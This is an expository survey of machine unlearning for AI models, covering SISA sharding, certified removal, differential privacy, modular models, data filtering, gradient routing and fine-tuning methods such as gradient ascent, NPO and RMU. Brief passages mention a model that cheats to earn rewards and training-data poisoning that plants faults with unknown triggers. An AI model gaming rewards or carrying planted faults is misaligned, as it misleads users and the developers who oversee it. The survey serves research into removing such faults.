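Composer suggests an answer to the strong form of the argument. Developers can collect what users teach the system, train a new checkpoint, test it, and restore the old one if something goes wrong. Every user then has a tested version. This is a good answer for a system with one shared set of weights, but it has drawbacks.

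If outside experts had two weeks to probe each version, Composer could change only 26 times a year instead of up to about 1,750. The automatic tests that fit into a five-hour cycle have gaps. Cursor noted when it released Composer 2.5 that existing benchmarks do not capture a model's communication style or its effort on a task very well. The flattery in GPT-4o was also partly a matter of style.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose each update lowers CodeBot's refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, and the developer tests each version with 1,000 new dangerous requests. If the rate is about 99%, chance alone moves the result by about 0.3 points, so she can't reliably detect the drop from one update to the next. After 100 updates, which takes three weeks on a five-hour cycle, CodeBot has lost ten points. She would easily notice this if she compared each version with the original release. Barez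 proposes a similar rule, which requires a new evaluation when a system moves too far from its tested state, though this would help only with behaviour that somebody is measuring.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users provide a further check, because a model that cheats to earn rewards annoys people who are trying to get work done. This argument is convincing for the broken tool calls, but much less so for faults that users enjoy, such as flattery, or cannot see, such as a security hole in working code. Such faults may go unnoticed for months, and by then, as with the goblins, a rollback would discard a lot of progress.

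Slow updates are also risky, because the world changes while the model's weights stay the same. Brecker and colleagues describe how the property company Zillow used a model to value houses it wanted to buy. Nobody adjusted the model as the market changed, so it overestimated prices. Zillow lost $304 million and closed its house-buying business in November 2021. A developer who delays every update for more testing may leave users with a carefully tested system that no longer suits their needs.

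Batching becomes much harder when each customer has a separate version. Jackson and colleagues are exploring models tailored to particular organisations. If Cursor updated a separate model for each of 1,000 organisations every five hours, it would have to run its tests about 4,800 times a day and find out why some versions had failed. It could probably automate most of that work. If a million users each taught their own copy, a developer might be able to test only a sample, and would then need evidence about how much the learning process could change the untested copies.

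## Can a system be built so that training data can be removed with proof?

A developer who traces a fault to particular training data can always retrain from scratch on the retain set. The forget set cannot affect the new weights because the training program never reads it. Other methods that remove data with proof aim for the same result with less computation, but most of them work only if the developer prepares for deletions before training begins.

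### The price of starting again

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, apply the standard of exact unlearning. They add that training on different data could produce the same weights. The finished weights therefore cannot prove that data was removed, and the proof has to come from the procedure that produced them.

The guarantee covers only the records that the developer left out. If faulty data remain in the retain set, the new model will learn from them again.

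Training a leading model takes a very large amount of computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 each, according to a post by its co-founder Sam McCandlish, reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

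Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for converting operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of the peak in use × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If training uses 25% of that speed and a chip costs $2 an hour, both within their ranges, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. The run would take 47 days on 100,000 chips. Across their full ranges, the cost varies from roughly $120 million to $560 million.

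The same assumptions would put Grok 4 above $1 billion. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg spreads hardware costs over the hardware's working life instead of using rental prices. Poleg estimates that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Repeating a run would also repeat its emissions, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates at 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent for Grok 4.

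Retraining is still much cheaper than developing a model for the first time. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments, which a developer with a working training recipe doesn't need to repeat. But some paid for synthetic training data, which the developer has to generate again if the model that generated it had learned from the forget set.

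The developer has to test the retrained model again as a new model, because the guarantee covers only which data the model was trained on, not how it behaves.

### Twenty small models instead of one

SISA training makes retraining cheaper without weakening its guarantee. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated, and Bourtoule and colleagues introduced it in the same paper. It has four steps:

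1. The developer divides the training records at random into shards, with each record in exactly one shard.
2. She trains a separate model on each shard. The models never exchange gradients, so a record can affect only the model for its own shard.
3. She divides each shard into slices. The model trains on slice one, and she saves a checkpoint. It then trains on slices one and two together, she saves another, and so on until it has trained on the whole shard.
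4. When a new case arrives, every model gives an answer and the most common answer wins.

To delete a record, the developer finds its shard and slice, restores the checkpoint from just before that slice, and retrains from there without the record. With a million records in 20 shards, she retrains one model on about 50,000 records and leaves the other 19 unchanged.

Slicing saves less than sharding. Suppose a shard has three slices. Training takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units of work, because each step covers all the slices so far. Deleting a record means repeating all 6 units if it is in slice one, 5 units if it is in slice two, and 3 units if it is in slice three. The average is 4.67, a saving of 22%. Even with very many slices, the average saving is only about a third, because the later steps take longest and are repeated most often.

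Sharding helps less as deletion requests accumulate. With 20 shards, a random deletion misses any given shard with probability 0.95, so 20 deletions all miss it with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The table shows what happens when the developer handles requests in batches.

| Deletions handled together | Chance that a given shard is untouched | Average number of shards to retrain, out of 20 |
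|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 |
| 20 | 36% | 12.8 |
| 60 | 5% | 19.1 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 19.9 |

Bourtoule and colleagues also found that sharding stopped saving time in their experiments once there were more than about three requests per shard, or 60 requests in this case.

If the developer instead handles 100 requests as they arrive, she retrains a shard 100 times, which takes about as much work as retraining everything five times. She could have waited and retrained everything once. SISA is therefore mainly useful for carrying out a few deletions promptly.

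Bourtoule and colleagues thought it realistic to assume few deletion requests, citing earlier research suggesting that people ask for about one record in a million to be deleted. A company can also save work by predicting who will ask. If users in one country request deletion far more often, the company can put their records in a few small shards. A developer worried about faulty data could do the same with data from a supplier she doesn't trust.

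### What sharding does to accuracy

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of photographed house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

It did much worse on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Handling 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster than full retraining, and the share of photographs whose correct class was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Splitting ImageNet into 20 shards leaves each model with about 64 photographs per class, compared with about 6,250 records per class for the shopping data, which have only two classes.

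Averaging the models' confidence in each class, instead of counting votes, recovered some of the lost accuracy. Starting from a model already trained on public photographs helped more. This kept the loss in top-five accuracy below one percentage point with 10 shards and a smaller collection of photographs. But SISA cannot remove anything the starting model learned from the public photographs.

A language model would be a hard case. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling formula, the loss includes the term B/D^β, where D is the amount of training data and β is estimated at about 0.28. Giving each model a twentieth of the text would multiply that term by about 2.3. Combining the models would reverse some of that increase, but the operator would have to run all 20 to produce each piece of text.

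Voting doesn't suit free text either, because 20 models will rarely write the same paragraph. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) used SISA to generate synthetic data, which posed a similar problem, so it pooled samples from all the models instead of taking a vote.

Many faults also involve too many records for sharding to help. If someone plants 250 documents, as Souly and colleagues did, and the developer splits her data randomly into 20 shards, every shard will almost certainly contain some of them, and she will have to retrain everything to remove them. Removing a whole category has the same problem, since its examples are normally in every shard. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) therefore uses structured subsets of the data, so that removing a class from an image classifier affects only some of the models.

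SISA can limit the harm from a single bad record before anyone finds it, because that record changes only one vote in 20.

### When the model's answers prompt the deletions

SISA's proof assumes that people choose what to delete without regard to how the models behave. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is often false, since people may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them.

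They show the problem with an artificial example. Suppose a training set contains 300 records and an identical copy of each one. The developer splits the 600 items at random into three shards. Each shard's model works like a lookup table, so it gives the right answer for records it has seen and a blank for all others. The majority answer is right only when the two copies are in different shards, which happens for about 200 of the 300 pairs.

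Someone now asks the developer to delete exactly the records that the system answers correctly. Each of the remaining 100 pairs has both copies in the same shard, so one model answers correctly, two give blanks, and the system gets all of them wrong. If the developer had retrained from scratch, she would have split the data again at random, and the system would have answered about two-thirds of them correctly. The results differ because SISA keeps the original split, and the deletion requests depended on that split.

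Gupta and colleagues also demonstrated the effect with neural networks trained on three collections of small images. They assumed that the individual models were public and guessed each image's shard by finding the model most confident about it. They then deleted the images that seemed to belong to half of the shards. The models for those shards were less accurate than the others more than half the time, whereas after full retraining they would be less accurate only half the time.

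Adding a modest amount of noise during training defeated this attack and reduced accuracy only slightly. Gupta and colleagues also proved that adding enough noise to the published answers restores the guarantee, but they concede that their theorem gives no useful protection in most realistic settings.

A developer repairing a fault usually looks for bad training data because the model has misbehaved, so her deletions depend on the model's answers. Strictly speaking, SISA's proof then no longer applies, although the dependence may be weak in practice because many faults would have appeared however she had split the data.

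### Removal with a small, known error

Certified removal allows a slight difference from retraining, provided that the developer can put a limit on it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define the limit using a number called ε (epsilon). For every set T of possible models:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(removal produces a model in T) ÷ P(retraining produces a model in T) ≤ e^ε

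If ε is 0, the two probabilities are always equal and the removal is exact. Suppose retraining would produce a spam filter that blocks a certain email 10% of the time. With an ε of 0.1, the removal method must produce such a filter between 9.0% and 11.1% of the time. With an ε of 1, the range widens to 3.7% to 27.2%, which is a much weaker guarantee. A looser version of the definition also allows a small probability, δ, that the limit fails.

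Their method makes one correction to the finished weights, called a Newton step:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ × gradient of the deleted example

H is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the correction larger in directions where the loss curves less.

Suppose the one-weight model with targets of 10, 2 and 4 is trained again, this time until the total squared error is as low as possible. The weight is then the average of the targets, 5.33. The gradient for the faulty 10 is 2 × (5.33 − 10) = −9.33. Each of the two remaining examples has a curvature of 2, so H is 4. The correction is −9.33 ÷ 4 = −2.33, and the new weight is 3, exactly the average of 2 and 4. The order of the examples does not matter because training always ends at the same lowest point.

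The step is exact for squared error because the curvature is the same everywhere. Guo and colleagues were more interested in logistic regression, a simple classifier whose curvature changes with the weights, so the step leaves a small error. Even a tiny error can reveal what was removed. Suppose only one email in a training set contains a certain rare word. A filter trained without that email gives the word a weight of zero, so a weight of 0.001 after the removal shows that the email was once there.

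They hide the error by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. This shifts the finished weights by a random amount, so an observer can't tell whether a small difference comes from the deleted example or from the noise. Each deletion adds to the possible error, so the developer keeps a running total and has to retrain from scratch when it exceeds what the noise can hide.

Training a model to tell handwritten 3s from 8s took 15.6 seconds, and a removal took 0.04 seconds. In a larger test with photographs of scenes, the developer could remove more than 10,000 examples before having to retrain, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Oddly shaped digits required larger corrections than typical ones. Faulty examples are often unusual too, so removing them may use up the allowance faster.

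### Why the certificate stops at simple models

The proof requires a loss with a single lowest point, and training has to reach it. The developer then knows where retraining would end and can bound the distance between that point and the result of the Newton step. Training a deep network can end at many different points, so a Newton step calculated near one of them has no such bound on its distance from the point retraining would reach. Guo and colleagues list deep networks as unsupported.

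Calculating the step is also difficult, because it requires the inverse of the Hessian, which is impractically large even for a small language model.

One workaround is to certify only the last part of the network. In the test with scenes, a large network trained on public photographs turned each picture into a list of features, and a simple classifier used those features to choose an answer. Guo and colleagues could remove examples from the classifier because the large network had never trained on them. This works well if the private or doubtful data affect only the classifier, but it can't remove a fault from the network that produces the features.

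### Limiting every example in advance

Training with differential privacy limits how much any one example can influence the finished model. The definition uses the same kind of ratio, but it compares training with and without one example and involves no removal step. To train a neural network this way, developers usually shorten each example's gradient if it exceeds a fixed length, then add random noise to each update.

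If a model meets this definition, its developer can do nothing about a deletion request and still satisfy Guo and colleagues' definition. Bourtoule and colleagues don't count this as unlearning, because the example still has some influence on the model. Reducing the limit on influence to zero would fix that, but the model would then learn nothing from any example.

The protection also weakens quickly for groups of examples, because ε is multiplied by the size of the group. If ε is 0.1 for one document, the probability of any outcome can change by a factor of at most about 1.1. For 250 documents, ε is 25 and the factor is about 72 billion, so the guarantee is useless against a planted fault of the size Souly and colleagues studied.

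Strong limits also make models less accurate. When Guo and colleagues trained an entire network with an ε of about 0.1 to recognise house numbers, it was right only 22.7% of the time. They then used a private network only to produce the features and added a classifier with certified removal on top, which raised accuracy to 71.2%. Removing data took 0.27 seconds, compared with more than an hour and a half for retraining.

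Google used differential privacy on a larger scale to train VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion weights. The privacy guarantee had an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so one sequence could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 7.4, with a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. Google reported that the model performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. So developers can train a language model this way, but few customers would choose it over a current one.

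### Certificates for deep networks

More recent methods extend certified removal to deep networks. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the trained model on the retain set, adding random noise as they go. The noise gradually hides the difference between a model that once learned from the forget set and one that never did. Their proof assumes nothing about the shape of the loss, so it avoids the main restriction on Guo and colleagues' method. But the noise reduces accuracy, and they tested the method on image classifiers, not large language models.

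Sometimes the developer no longer has the original data. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) uses a substitute dataset with similar statistical properties and adds more noise when the substitute is less similar. That could help a company that inherited a model, if it can judge how similar the substitute is to the original.

These certificates are not yet available for the models most people use. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to mid-2026 on gradient ascent and other methods for changing a finished language model. None of the methods produced a model that matched one retrained without the forget set. The researchers argue that hazardous knowledge and planted faults are the cases in which anything short of that match is inadequate.

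### Language models with removable parts

Since nobody can yet certify removal from an ordinary large language model, some researchers build the model differently. FlexOlmo, which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI described in 2025, trains different parts of the model on different owners' data. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which the model contains several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses which ones process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together. In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains one separately, alongside a fixed copy of a public model, and contributes the finished weights without sharing the data.

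If an owner withdraws, the operator deletes that owner's expert and its part of the router. The remaining weights never learned from the owner's data, so the result is the same system the developers would have assembled without that owner. The proof comes from how the system was built and doesn't require calculating the data's influence, much as when a whole shard is deleted in SISA.

Shi and colleagues tested versions of FlexOlmo with up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. The public model combined with the separately trained experts outperformed the public model alone by an average of 41%. This combined model also outperformed a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data together, using the same amount of computation.

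But FlexOlmo can remove only a whole expert without further training. To delete one document, the owner has to retrain the expert that learned from it, and any copy in the public data would remain. The proof also fails if developers fine-tune the combined model, because the shared weights may then learn from answers the removed expert helped produce. Commercial chatbots go through a lot of such post-training.

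Removable experts also create more systems to test. Seven optional experts allow 128 combinations. For instance, tests of the full model do not show how it behaves without its medical expert, because the router will then send medical questions to experts trained on something else.

A system can also store facts outside the model's weights. Guo and colleagues note that removal is trivial for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its examples and compares each new case with them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. During pretraining, their model learns to look up facts, such as a person's date of birth, in a database. The loss excludes the retrieved facts, so training doesn't reward the model for memorising them.

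An operator can delete a database entry completely, but that does not prove that the model has no other source for the fact. The fact may also be stored in the weights if the model was trained on a sentence that the researchers failed to mark, and only testing can show how often this happens. The method also suits facts, such as a wrong birthday, better than habits, such as flattery, which have no database entry to delete.

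### Keeping data out, or keeping them in one place

Filtering removes unwanted documents before training, so the documents it catches never directly affect the weights. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

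This is strong evidence, but it comes from measurement, not proof. The developer can prove that the model never trained on a document that the filter removed, but can't prove that the model learned nothing similar from the documents that got through. A filter that catches 99% of 25,000 bad documents still misses 250, and Souly and colleagues planted a fault with that many. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt.

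Filtering also requires the developer to know in advance what to exclude. If she discovers a new kind of bad data after release, she has to filter again and retrain from scratch.

Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the data but tries to confine what the model learns from them to certain weights. The developer reserves some weights for a subject such as biology and labels text on that subject. When the model trains on labelled text, she blocks the updates to all the other weights. If a biology text would change an ordinary weight by 3 and a reserved weight by 2, the ordinary weight stays the same and the reserved weight still changes by 2. After training, she can remove most of what the model knows about biology by setting the reserved weights to zero.

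The separation may be incomplete. While the reserved weights are active, they affect the model's answers and therefore the gradients for the ordinary weights. The Hessian describes the same kind of spread from one weight to another. The developer can reduce this spread by switching off the reserved weights when the model trains on other subjects, but only for text she has labelled correctly.

Even so, labelling errors do less harm here than in filtering. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in biology, they tend to store what the model learns from unlabelled biology texts too. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version, selective gradient masking, by training a small model on English Wikipedia and then removing its knowledge of biology. When some of the labels were wrong, their method removed more of that knowledge than filtering did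 for the same loss of other knowledge.

They also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on biology. This took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal response to chosen topics. The slower recovery suggests that masking removed more of the knowledge, but it does not establish how much could remain. The developer also has to choose the subjects before training, so she could reserve weights for biology but not for a habit nobody had thought of, like ChatGPT's goblins.

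## What do fast unlearning methods do to a large language model?

A developer who finds bad data in a finished language model may not have prepared for deletions and may be unable to afford retraining. She still has one cheap option, which is to fine-tune the model until the fault seems to have gone. Most methods of this kind follow one recipe, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write as a single loss:

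total loss = a × forget loss + b × retain loss + d × distance from the original model

The forget loss falls as the model moves away from the forget set. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse at everything else, and the last term discourages large changes to the model. The developer chooses a, b and d and can set any of them to zero. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

### Training in reverse

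Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It reverses the usual update:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × gradient of the loss on the forget set

Developers hope this undoes what the model learned from those examples. In the one-weight model that trained on a faulty 10, then 2, then 4, the weight ended at 3.75, but the correct weight was 2.5. At the same learning rate, each step of gradient ascent moves the weight away from 10 by half the distance between them. The weight goes from 3.75 to 0.63, then −4.06, then −11.09. The first step already passes the correct weight, and every later step is larger. A lower learning rate would take the weight past 2.5 more slowly, but the developer would need to know the correct weight to stop there.

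A language model's loss on each word of a text is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives that word. In ordinary training, the push on the word's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it fades as the model learns. Gradient ascent applies the same push in the opposite direction, so the push grows as p falls and is strongest on text the model has already forgotten.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They studied it using TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a Llama model with seven billion weights on all 200, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Nothing else in the model's training mentions these authors, so retraining only means repeating the fine-tuning without the ones to be forgotten. This takes little enough computation that researchers can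 compare the retrained model with the unlearned one.

When gradient ascent was used to make a model forget two authors, the model came closest to the retrained one at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. With 10 or 20 authors, a statistical test could always distinguish the two models. The unlearned model's general ability soon fell to zero, and it wrote gibberish.

### Adding data to keep

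The usual correction is to train on the retain set at the same time:

loss = −(loss on the forget set) + b × (loss on the retain set)

This helps, but the two terms can conflict. Training the one-weight model to its lowest total squared error gave a weight of 5.33, while the correct weight without the 10 was 3. The combined loss is lowest at a weight of −4 when b = 1 and at 2.63 when b = 10. She would get exactly 3 by dropping the forget term, which amounts to training on the retain set alone.

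*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) attributes such failures to statistical dependence between the forget set and the rest of the data. If the forget set is a random sample of the data, a retrained model would do about as well on it as on new text of the same kind. A method that pushes performance on the forget set below that level also makes the model worse at new text. The paper shows that in logistic regression, combining ascent and descent can move a model steadily further from the retrained one. Forgetting should do less damage when the forget set has little in common with the rest of the data.

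### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation, or NPO, to stop pushing once the model has forgotten. They adapted it from a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as rejected and uses no preferred ones. If p is the model's current probability for an answer and p₀ is the original model's, the loss is:

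NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The resulting update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight for each example:

weight = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

With β = 1, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value and 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. A smaller β makes the weight fall more slowly, and as β approaches 0 the method becomes gradient ascent. For logistic regression, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that under gradient ascent the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO they drift only in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so the drift slows down but does not stop.

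NPO with a retain term was the only method tested that could forget 20 authors, match the retrained model on the statistical test and keep most of the model's general ability. When asked about a forgotten author, the model gave a fluent wrong answer in the usual style, as a model that had never read about the author might. Giving the retain term more weight improved the match, up to a point. The researchers suggest that the retain term preserves the sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts.

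The test compares the probabilities each model assigns to true and false answers about the forgotten authors. A good result does not rule out large differences on other subjects.

### Scrambling what the model sees

The forget losses so far all act on the model's answers. RMU, which stands for representation misdirection for unlearning, acts on its internal activity instead. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. In its usual form, given in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), RMU picks one layer and minimises:

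loss = |activity on forget text − c × u|² + b × |activity on retain text − the original activity on it|²

Here u is a random direction and c sets how far to push. Suppose the chosen layer outputs two numbers, (3, −1) for a passage on virology and (0, 2) for a recipe. With u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, training pushes the output for the virology passage towards (6, 8) while keeping the recipe's at (0, 2). The later layers then receive numbers that have nothing to do with virology, so they cannot produce a sensible answer.

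Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed the approach in *The WMDP Benchmark* to make models less useful for building weapons. Their first version pushed the model's activity towards that of a "novice" in the subject rather than in a random direction. It cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A model with 34 billion weights lost more on MMLU, falling from 72.9% to 69.0%.

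Those averages don't show that the damage was concentrated in a few subjects. Zephyr kept its college biology and computer science but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security, which a medical student or a network engineer might need. The researchers used Wikipedia articles as their retain set, so the model wasn't trained on which nearby knowledge to keep. They had also collected texts closer to the subject, but found that training on those tended to teach the model the unwanted knowledge again.

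They updated only three neighbouring layers, which saves memory. The weights in the other layers did not change, so any effect the forget set had on them remains.

The direction of the push can also have side effects. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (*Beyond forgetting*, 2026) chose directions associated with particular concepts and found that they could change a model's truthfulness, its refusals or the sentiment of its writing. They see this as both a possible way to add useful behaviour and a hidden risk. A developer who has used RMU to remove one subject should therefore retest behaviours unrelated to it.

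Some methods subtract weights directly. Lizzo and Heck (2026) describe one of these, task vectors, in *Unlearning in LLMs*. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour, takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and subtracts it from the original. This difference also contains whatever else the copy learned, so removing one skill can damage a similar one. *Unmerge* (2026) instead learns a vector for the forget set so that the model left after subtraction behaves internally like one trained on the retain set.

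### How much damage each method does

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, November 2026) compared eleven methods. The table gives some of its results for a Llama model with eight billion weights that had to forget 20 of TOFU's authors. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column measures how hard it is for an outsider to tell from the model's odd answers what it has unlearned.

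| Method | Forgetting | Keeping other data | Hiding the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| NPO | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| RMU | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

RMU did best on the first two measures, but its strange answers revealed that the model had unlearned something. The results also changed a lot with the size of the forget set. With 10 authors to forget, gradient ascent kept nearly everything (0.99) because it forgot almost nothing (0.02). NPO kept less when forgetting two authors (0.32) than when forgetting 20. None of the eleven methods met all of the researchers' criteria, which also included whether a developer can produce evidence of a deletion.

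An unlearning method that worked on one forget set may not be safe on the next. *PreUnlearn* (2026) therefore tries to predict, before any unlearning, which other knowledge a forget set puts at risk.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that people call "unlearning". Removal takes away the effect of particular training data on the weights, while suppression stops the model from producing certain outputs. Someone who wants her medical records deleted is asking for removal, and her request may have nothing to do with what the model writes. A film studio that objects to pictures of its hero may care only about suppression.

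They make three claims about what these goals can achieve. One is that removing data in practice means training a new model on cleaned data, because a model is not a database. This works only for material that someone can identify. A developer can leave out a particular paper on designing viruses, but not the general idea of how to make a toxic molecule, because a model may piece that together from many harmless texts.

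Removing data also does not guarantee anything about a model's outputs. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrain from scratch, and the new model might still draw a very similar character, because generative models combine what they have learned elsewhere. Faults can also persist. Perfectly removing users' ratings from GPT-4o's training would not have guaranteed frank answers, since other data can teach a model to flatter.

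Finally, Bogen and colleagues claim that suppression is always imperfect, because a filter can block certain outputs but cannot control what people do with the rest. They compare generative models to the personal computer, which people use both to commit fraud and to write musicals. To suppress every harmful use, a developer would have to foresee every context in which somebody might use an answer.

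Fast unlearning methods change a model's weights, so they appear to remove information, but their designers mostly judge them by the model's outputs. In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), Yoon, Jun and No argue that the term should be reserved for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a precisely defined forget set. They instead classify gradient ascent and NPO as making certain outputs less likely, and RMU as obscuring the model's internal activity.

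The name affects what researchers measure. TOFU compares each model with a retrained one, but some later papers that use TOFU leave out that comparison and only check that the model no longer gives the right answers. WMDP has no retrained model to compare with. A model that refuses every question would do very well on a test that rewards wrong or missing answers, even though a retrained model would still get some answers partly right.

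Suppose a company trained a model, without permission, on another firm's worked solutions to mathematics problems. Fine-tuning could stop the model from answering those problems. But if the solutions also made it better at mathematics in general, that improvement would remain. According to Yoon, Jun and No, the model should keep the improvement only if a model retrained without the solutions would have it too.

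Sometimes the two goals are mathematically incompatible, because the further a developer suppresses a subject beyond what retraining would achieve, the less her model can resemble the retrained one. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) derives a condition for this in work on materials science. If a retrained model would get 20% of the questions on some subject wrong, and the developer wants the unlearned model to get 75% wrong, the ε in the definition of certified removal must be at least log(0.75/0.20), or about 1.3. That is a weaker guarantee than an ε of 1, which already allows a probability of 10% to become 27%.

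Suppression may be all that a developer needs. A version of ChatGPT that stopped mentioning goblins would have satisfied nearly everyone. Suppression is much less adequate for a planted fault with an unknown trigger, because the developer can't check that she has suppressed an output she doesn't know how to produce.

### The same data in a different order

A fast method might still produce a model close to the retrained one, even if its designers judged it only by outputs. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that it can do so reliably in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They count an unlearned model as equivalent to the retrained one if the average squared difference between their predictions on test inputs is small enough. They call a method "local" if it uses only gradients from the forget set, as gradient ascent and NPO do when they have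 no retain term.

Language models learn in stages, and a local method works from the finished weights, with no record of the order of those stages. The one-weight model ended at 3.75 when the faulty 10 came first and at 6.25 when it came last, but retraining gives 2.5 either way. Gradient ascent moves the first model's weight to 0.63 after one step and −4.06 after two, and the second model's to 4.38 and then 1.56. The first model passes the correct weight during its first step and the second model during its second, so no fixed number of steps suits both. Each step also widens the gap between the two weights, from 2.5 to 3.75 to 5.63.

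Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Each stage fits its own data, with a penalty for moving far from the previous stage's weights, so the two models end up with different weights. Both then go through the same gradient ascent on the same forget set.

To see what happens to the gap, we can subtract one model's update from the other's. The right answers in the forget set are the same for both models and cancel out, leaving:

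gap after t steps = (I + M)^t × initial gap

M = (2 × learning rate ÷ k) × XᵀX

X is the table of inputs in the forget set, with one row for each of its k examples. M is the learning rate multiplied by the Hessian, so this is the earlier formula for how a bad example's effect changes during training, with a plus sign instead of a minus. Gradient ascent therefore widens the gap between the two models in the directions where the loss curves upwards and leaves it unchanged in all the others, so it never brings the models closer together.

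The theorem shows that, after some initial number of steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least a positive constant times (1 + ρ)^(2t), where t is the number of steps and ρ is a weighted average of the growth rates that apply to the initial gap. If ρ is 0.1, this lower bound grows by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 14,000, in 50 steps.

If two models' estimates of a delivery time differ by 10 minutes, at least one of them is 5 or more minutes away from any single target. So when the gap is large enough, the two models can't both closely match the retrained one. A developer can't solve this by choosing a better number of steps in advance, because the right number depends on the training history, which the method doesn't use.

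Yu and colleagues summarise the conflict as an "impossibility triangle". When a model has learned in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, ignoring the training history and matching the retrained model.

The proof covers gradient ascent on linear models, not deep networks. It does not apply to methods that also use the retain set, that prepare for unlearning during training, as SISA does, or that come with a certificate. It also describes what happens after many steps, when gradient ascent would have ruined most models anyway, and developers usually stop long before then. The case against fast methods in practice therefore depends on whether order matters within the first few steps.

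### Four orders, five models

To find out, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They taught each model, in four stages, to follow instructions, answer questions about TOFU's fictional authors, solve mathematics problems and refuse unsafe requests. The first three stages always came in that order, but the refusal stage could come in any position. They then made every model unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a variant of NPO that does not compare the model with its original version.

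This is a good design because removing the refusals always leaves the same three stages in the same order, so all four versions of a model share one retrained target.

Models that had learned to refuse at different times diverged within a few steps. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, differed by over 20% depending on when the model had learned to refuse. The divergence also appeared at other learning rates.

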